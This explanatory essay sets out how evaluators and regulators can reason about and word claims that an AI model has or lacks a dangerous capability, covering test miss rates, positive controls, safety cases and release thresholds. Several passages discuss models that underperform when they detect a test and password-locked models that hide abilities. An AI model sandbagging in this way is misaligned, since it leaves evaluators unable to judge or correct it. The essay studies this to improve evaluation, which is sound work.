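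Kaur also shows that the asymmetry can reverse when the question is how often a model does something. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of requests of a certain kind, and a tester sends 520 such requests. If no answer is harmful, the odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. One harmful answer is weaker evidence. It lowers those odds by a factor of about 7, because the higher rate would be expected to produce about five harmful answers. If both possible rates are a hundred times smaller, finding no harmful answers lowers the odds by only 3%, while finding one nearly doubles them. Rates of serious misuse may well be closer to these smaller ones, although Kaur notes that the real rates are largely unmeasured.

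### When nobody has run the model

A verified success by A proves that A has the capability, but the regulator still has to infer that B has it. If 95% of successors keep an ability of this kind, the regulator can be about 95% sure that B has it, and a hundred more successes by A would not raise that figure.

A's failures lose even more of their value as evidence about B. Suppose a thorough test leaves only a 2% chance that A could attack the water utility, and that one in four new flagships gains such an ability when its predecessor lacked it. The chance that B has it is then about 26%. Even if a perfect test showed that A lacked the ability, that chance would fall only to 25%, because nearly all the risk comes from the upgrade.

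A claim that an unreleased model has a capability can be justified, but it needs more support than the same claim about a model that testers have run. The best starting point is a close predecessor that has demonstrated the capability. Claude Mythos 5 usually completed the attack in the Firefox test, so an evaluator could reasonably have said, before Anthropic published the result, that Mythos 5.1 could do it too. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 "has" the ability to help people make known biological weapons had a weaker basis, because it relied on precautionary judgements about earlier models.

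Inferring a capability from an earlier model's evaluations also requires that successors keep abilities of that kind. Programming skill did carry over from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which Anthropic describes as a notable improvement in advanced software engineering. But Anthropic also experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. Whether or not Opus 4.7 ended up weaker than Opus 4.6 at hacking, outsiders can't safely assume that a developer will never try to remove such a skill.

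If the claim depends on a fitted curve, the new model should be close to the models used to fit that curve. Hu and colleagues predicted a programming success rate almost exactly, for a model not much larger than those used in their fit. The suggestion that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025 relied on extrapolating well beyond anything METR had then measured, and it proved far too high.

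The whole range of plausible forecasts should also lie above the level that matters. Before METR published a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue's estimates ranged from 5.4 to 27.1 hours, depending on the method. They supported the claim that the model's horizon was longer than 4 hours, but not that it was longer than 12, even though the main estimate was 16. METR's later interval of 8.5 to 55 hours confirmed the 4-hour claim but did not settle the 12-hour one.

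### A test that does not match the harm

An ability that shows up reliably in tests may not be the one being claimed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little biological training answered questions and wrote code on a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on a virology test from 0.05 to 0.28. These results may not justify saying that the models could help a beginner make a virus, because the study tested only work done on a computer.

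*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of this. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five practical tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only ordinary internet sources. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

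This result doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues estimate from the pooled data that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an upper limit of about 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit for novices in the laboratory in mid-2025, but not against a modest one. Newer models and more practised users could do better.

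The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, matches the harm closely, because it was a break-in at a real company.

Testers also have to rule out other explanations for a success, such as leaked answers. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning and found that it had largely memorised a public data set of causes and effects. They also describe BERT, an older language model that was good at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It relied heavily on shortcuts, such as whether the sentences shared words, and did much worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Leaked answers can't explain a result that nobody had reached before, such as the new minimum that an unreleased Claude model proved in August 2026 for the share of zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis.

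The claim that B can attack the water utility falls well short of these standards. Nobody has shown A doing it, the exercises differ from a real attack in important ways, and B's forecast range of 40% to 83% is too wide to establish whether B would exceed a threshold near the middle of that range. The regulator could claim more narrowly, and with some confidence, that B can solve most of the exercises that A solves reliably, unless B's developer has tried to remove the skill.

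### Updating after a failed test

Suppose outside testers get access to B. Before they start, the regulator needs an initial estimate from the trend. Say experts think the attack would take a model with a capability index of about 162. The forecast for B was 164. If such forecasts have a standard deviation of seven points, there is about a 60% chance that B is above the required level.

B then fails the test. To see what this means, imagine 100 models in B's position, 60 with the capability and 40 without. Assume there are no false positives, so none of the 40 passes. If the test misses a real ability 30% of the time, 42 of the 60 capable models pass and 18 fail. B is one of the 58 models that fail, and 18 of those have the capability, so the chance that B has it is about 31%. If the test misses a real ability only 5% of the time, 3 of 43 failing models have it, or about 7%. In general,

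P(capable | failed) = prior × miss rate / (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

where the prior is the estimate before the test.

| Miss rate of the test | Prior of 30% | Prior of 60% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 47% | 84% |
| 30% | 11% | 31% | 73% |
| 5% | 2% | 7% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 8% |

The prior matters a great deal. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand should still put the chance at 31% after a good test, the same as someone who started at 60% and ran a much worse test. Two experts can therefore read the same report and reasonably disagree about B, and they should state their priors so that others can see why.

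In this example, a success would settle the question only because the test has no false positives. If 5% of models without the ability passed anyway, perhaps because some answers had leaked, B would still have about a 5% chance of lacking it after a success. After a failure, the chance that B had the ability would be 32% instead of 31%.

Repeating the test may help less than expected. Two independent tests that each miss a capable model 30% of the time would both miss it only 9% of the time, and two failures would lower the 60% estimate to 12%. But suppose that 20% of capable models always fail because the test software lacks a tool they need, and that chance accounts for the other misses. Repeating the test can't reveal those models, so the estimate can't fall below about 23%, however often B fails.

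It is therefore important to count the tests correctly. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without the first expert's notes. Even a fixed list of prompts can provide less information than its length suggests. If the prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

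### Where a miss rate could come from

The 30% and the 5% are invented, and real reports seldom contain such a figure. Kaur proposes measuring it with a *positive control*, a model that testers already know has the capability. Kaur observes that developers often build such models but almost never report how frequently their tests detect the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models could serve as positive controls. An organisation could give its testers a mixture of locked and genuinely weak models, without saying which is which, and count how many of the locked ones they identify as capable.

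Measuring a low miss rate this way takes many controls. If testers detected the ability in 19 of 20 control models, the observed miss rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. With that rate and the same 60% prior, there would still be about a 24% chance that B has the capability after a test failed to find it, rather than 7%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the testers would need about 59 controls with no misses. Building one model with 59 hidden abilities would be cheaper than building 59 models, but a test that missed one of those abilities might miss many of the others for the same reason.

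Researchers could also revisit past findings that a model lacked an ability, retest those models with the best methods now available, and count how often the findings were wrong. They should choose the findings at random, since people tend to recheck results they already doubt. Project Naptime's reversal of Meta's result is famous partly because the gap was so large, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

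Neither method measures B's miss rate directly. A control model hides its ability in the way its builders chose, and B might hide its own differently or not at all. Kaur warns that if B behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested, the miss rate measured on the control will be too low. The regulator should therefore give a range. If the miss rate is between 5% and 30%, the chance that B has the capability is between 7% and 31%.

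### Why tests struggle to set upper limits

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may later find a better prompt, better tools or a cheap form of further training that brings it out. They add that a model can learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks while working on it.

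*What Lies Beyond Perception* extends the problem to the evaluator. It describes any agent by the inputs that agent can tell apart. A model that can't distinguish two situations has to respond to them in the same way, and the same limit applies to whoever scores the answers. For example, an evaluator who can't tell a novel attack from nonsense will record a success as a failure. A second evaluator can check the first, but there will be inputs the second can't tell apart either.

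These arguments convincingly rebut the claim that B could never carry out the attack under any conditions, but regulators rarely need a claim that strong. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, it would be enough to know that likely attackers could not get B to help them. Goemans and colleagues match the amount of elicitation to the attacker's sophistication. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur. For a sophisticated attacker, testers should keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more work brings little gain.

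Testers can fine-tune B and use a version without trained refusals, which gives them an advantage over the public, who get only the monitored product. Testers lose that advantage if someone steals the weights, and they may never have it over a government, which could have better training data from a private collection of software flaws. A limit of this kind should therefore name the attacker, assume the weights are secure, and have an expiry date, since amateurs next year will have better tools than amateurs now.

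Several lines of evidence can support a stronger conclusion than one test if they would go wrong for different reasons. Testers might find that B fails the whole attack, that it fails one indispensable step even after fine-tuning, and that its other scores fit the developer's trend too well to suggest a hidden jump. Better tools could overturn the first result without affecting the other two. But if B has learned to underperform whenever it detects a test, all three could be wrong. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work in which researchers trained models to imitate the whole capability profile of a weaker model, so even a consistent pattern of low scores doesn't rule out such underperformance.

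### Safety cases and their stated assumptions

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already write them. An inability argument is a safety case that relies on the system being too weak to do serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that divides the claim into several capability limits and gives evidence that the system exceeds none of them. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a demanding version. The model must fail the test tasks even after fine-tuning, there must be reason to think fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, and the testers must be about as good as real users at finding ways to cause harm. The argument must also cover anything the model learns and any changes made to it while it is in use.

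In their safety case for cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues state the assumption behind each inference, such as that the exercises represent a real attack. They also list *defeaters*, reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. For example, testers may have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly, and attackers may have secret tools. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist for finding more defeaters. Its suggestions include checking whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout the argument and covering at least one route to harm that nobody is discussing in the literature.

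A safety case can't prove that a model lacks a capability, and neither can a test. Goemans and colleagues leave some assumptions without evidence, including that they have identified every important way in which testers could underestimate a model. But a safety case lets critics challenge a particular assumption instead of a general reassurance. Goemans and colleagues would also like to assign a probability to each claim, because their template treats claims as either true or false. If a case needs eight independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only about 66%.

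Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require such a list of assumptions, with a justification for each and a review by outside experts. They argue that without adequate justification, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond the specific tests it took. That rule is sensible for claims of safety but would be too strict if applied to every inference, since a 7% estimate based on a doubtful assumption is still more useful to a regulator than no estimate.

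Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability have also become harder to make because models have improved. In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers had implicitly relied on low scores to justify releases. In the same article, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. In February 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate its AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models rather than rely solely on that judgement.

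### Acting without asserting

How likely a danger has to be before a regulator acts depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a harmless one. Kaur derives the standard rule from decision theory, which amounts to delaying release when

P(capable) > 1 / (1 + L)

If releasing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the regulator should delay B when the chance that it is dangerous is above about 9%. The 31% chance that remains after the weaker test would justify a delay, but the 7% that remains after the better test would not. If the release would do a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the regulator should delay B after either test.

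At that higher cost, a test would have to miss fewer than 0.7% of capable models to bring a 60% prior below the limit. Showing that a test is this sensitive would take around 450 positive controls without a miss, and nobody is likely to build that many. The regulator would do better to decide on safeguards now than to wait for a test that could show they were unnecessary. Many safeguards also cost less than a delay, so they are worth having even at lower probabilities.

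None of this justifies saying that B *has* the capability. No formula gives the confidence needed to say that, but 31% and even 60% are clearly too low. A false statement could lead other governments to act on a danger that doesn't exist, and a later evaluator might use it as a premise about B's successor.

OpenAI took precautions against a dangerous capability without claiming that the capability existed when it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, in July 2025. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model had this ability, but that releasing it without such protections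 would have been deeply irresponsible. Anthropic similarly said that it deployed Claude Opus 4 under a higher standard than it was sure was needed.

News coverage can easily drop this distinction. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has "raises" in its headline and "might raise" in the first line of the article. The careful wording is also too imprecise to show changes in the evidence. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5, so readers couldn't tell whether its evidence had become stronger between the two releases, or by how much. They could have if OpenAI had given even rough probabilities.

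### Wording that follows the evidence

A claim about a capability should include the conditions under which testers looked for it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim that omits these conditions is only about a test configuration. For example, "B cannot exploit this flaw" may mean only that B failed with one prompt and no debugger.

Saying that a model "can" do something may also refer either to its average performance or to the most it can achieve. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes these, noting that the first takes a large sample to measure, while a few long and realistic attempts may reveal the second. In a small study, testers can also help when a model meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability, such as a CAPTCHA. A success obtained this way supports "B can do this with occasional human help", but not "B usually succeeds". That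 is still worrying if attackers can provide the same help.

Numbers need similar care. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is about 1% of prompts. Users would want to know the rate per response, since they receive individual responses, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses it sampled, five per prompt, were harmful.

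The table gives wording that would fit different states of evidence about B.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| B succeeds repeatedly on a task that closely matches the harm | "B can do this with these tools and this budget" |
| A does so, and B is a close successor that has probably kept the ability | "B can very probably do this, because A can" |
| Only a trend, with a range that crosses the threshold | "We put the chance at about 60%" |
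| B fails a test with a measured miss rate of 5% | "We did not find the ability, and put the remaining chance at about 7%" |
| B fails a test with an unknown miss rate | "B did not do this in our test", followed by the conditions |
| Nobody has run a serious test | "We have not tested for this" |

"We cannot rule it out" would be true in the last four cases, and arguably in the second, so it is a poor summary of any of them. After the better test of B, the regulator might instead write that testers with a stated budget spent two weeks on a version without refusals and did not get B to complete the simulated attack. The regulator might add that there is still about a 7% chance that B could complete it, and that safeguards are necessary because a successful attack on the water supply would do far more harm than a delay. A reader who disagrees could then see the basis for the decision and dispute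 the test, the estimate or the judgement about harm.
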